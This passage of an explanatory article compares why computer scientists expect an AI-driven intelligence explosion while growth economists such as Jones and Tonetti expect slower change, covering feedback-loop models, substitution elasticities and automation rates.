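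The author cites METR's time horizons as evidence and argues that the trend will extend to physical work. That is a big step from METR's well-specified computer tasks, and physical work also requires manufacturing robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. Jones also cautions in slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American government's 2005 contest for them.

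Other economists have found that automation can outweigh Baumol's cost disease even when tasks are poor substitutes. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive at a task as data about it accumulate. Under some conditions, they improve as quickly at the next task to be automated as at those they already do, and automation then continues until production depends entirely on capital.

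### Several loops at once

Tom Davidson worked with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on a model that gives AI its own place. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, summarise the results. In an ordinary economy, output pays for capital and capital produces more output, but the returns diminish, so growth remains steady. If AI can do some tasks in every sector, including research, several more loops appear:

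- AI workers help to produce goods, and part of the proceeds pays for more chips, on which more AI workers can run.
- AI workers find better algorithms, which make each chip more productive.
- AI workers design better chips, so the same money buys more computing power.
- AI workers speed up research in other fields, which makes the whole economy more productive and leaves more to invest.

Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output through all the feedback loops combined, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

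The condition for explosive growth depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If returns match past estimates and automation is spread equally over all sectors, AI needs to take over only 13 per cent of tasks for growth to become explosive, and 8 per cent to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because researchers have had much better returns from improving chips than from most other work.

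In one rough calculation, fully automating software research, with a small amount of automation everywhere else, could produce infinite output within six years. If the feedback loops are only just strong enough to do this, it could take many decades.

These numbers come from a model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. If tasks that account for 13 per cent of spending become infinitely productive, Jones and Tonetti's static formula gives a one-time gain in output of about 6 per cent, but an infinite gain if the elasticity is set to 1. Davidson and colleagues say they consider bottlenecks important, and present their result as a statement of what is possible.

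They also show that AI can overcome the bottlenecks by taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of how fast. While capital's share of income is stable,

growth of income per person = growth in people's productivity + 1.43 × automation rate.

For income to grow by 20 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by almost 14 per cent a year, halving about every five years. At the historical rate for private business, it halves about every 40 years, and at the rate for the computer industry, about every 17. Explosive growth therefore requires automation about eight times as fast as the historical rate for private business, sustained for as long as the growth lasts.

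Economists had considered explosive growth before. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, machines first raise wages by making human work more valuable and later lower them by replacing it, while economic growth becomes at least ten times faster. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theoretical literature in 2020 and found a wide range of possible outcomes, including explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections in 2023 and judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

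Near-term forecasts are far lower, and economists disagree about those too. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table describes computer scientists who expect an intelligence explosion and economists who expect growth to change slowly. Some people in each field hold other views.

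| Question | Computer scientists | Economists | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is growing? | The ability of AI systems | Output and income | Different quantities |
| Is AI a tool or a worker? | A worker that companies can copy | A machine that takes over particular tasks | Partly about facts |
| How easily does AI replace people? | Very easily, within a task | Poorly, between tasks | Mostly different quantities |
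| Do ideas get harder to find? | Yes, but perhaps slowly enough in AI software | Yes, and quickly in the economy as a whole | Different fields of research |
| How quickly will automation arrive? | Within years | Over decades | About facts |
| Which data count? | AI tests and company records from recent years | National statistics since 1950 or earlier | About how to weigh evidence |

A forecast that AI progress will become ten times faster and a forecast that the economy will grow by 2.5 per cent a year can both be correct. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The two forecasts conflict only under some assumptions about how much a given gain in AI ability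 adds to output. AI researchers rarely measure that effect, and economists who build growth models mostly infer it from older machines.

**Tool or worker.** A tool makes its user more productive, so its value is limited by the number of users, whereas a worker adds to the workforce. The weak-links model already treats machines as workers at the tasks they have taken over, and gives them no role in the others. The factual question is how general AI systems are. Past machines did one job each, so automating another job took another invention. A system that can learn most jobs would automate them in quick succession, and the smooth historical trend would be a poor guide to its effects. Today's AI systems are far more general than earlier machines at computer work, but they are much less general at physical work.

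The phrase "elasticity of substitution" refers to different things in the two debates. When a computer scientist says that AI can replace programmers, the claim is about one task. Jones and Tonetti agree, and assume perfect substitution within a task. Their low elasticity is between tasks, where more software does little to make up for a shortage of nurses. Almost nobody disputes that. The dispute is about which tasks people will still have to do, and for how long.

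Computer scientists who think that experiments or research taste will hold back automated laboratories are making a weak-links argument about AI research. Jones makes the same argument, remarking that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Economists and computer scientists use the same equation and accept that β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find. But they apply the equation to different kinds of research, with very different values of r. An economist who doubts an intelligence explosion because ideas are getting harder to find across the economy is using the wrong value of r, and so is a computer scientist who expects medicine or construction to improve as quickly as algorithms.

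The disagreement about the speed of automation has the largest effect on forecasts. If AI and robots can do nearly every task by the early 2030s, the low elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters, and even Jones and Tonetti's model would produce an explosion. If the remaining tasks are automated at the historical rate, the economy would still be growing at close to its usual pace in 2040, even if AI companies had extremely capable systems by then. The evidence from AI research supports fast automation of computer work. There is much less evidence about the rest of the economy, where the economists' examples of slow adoption are more relevant.

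Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 70 years of data, which protects them from mistaking a boom for a lasting change. But the data end in 2023 at the latest, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. Coey doubts that quantities estimated from such data will stay the same as AI improves. Computer scientists rely on much newer evidence, but it covers a short period, a few companies and the kinds of task AI does best. Neither record includes an economy in which AI could do most of the work, so both sides have to extrapolate, and the economists' longer record does not make their extrapolation safe.

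### Researchers between the two camps

The two camps share some people and arguments, even though their forecasts differ. Korinek is one of Davidson's co-authors and also co-wrote the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion. He is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, called on economists and governments to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". Jones and Tonetti presented their paper at METR. Among technologists, François Chollet and Ramez Naam emphasise bottlenecks and diminishing returns, much as growth economists do.

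Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that a change that takes 30 years instead of five can be just as large in the end. He also argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but not necessarily the harms. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of American output, on AI safety.
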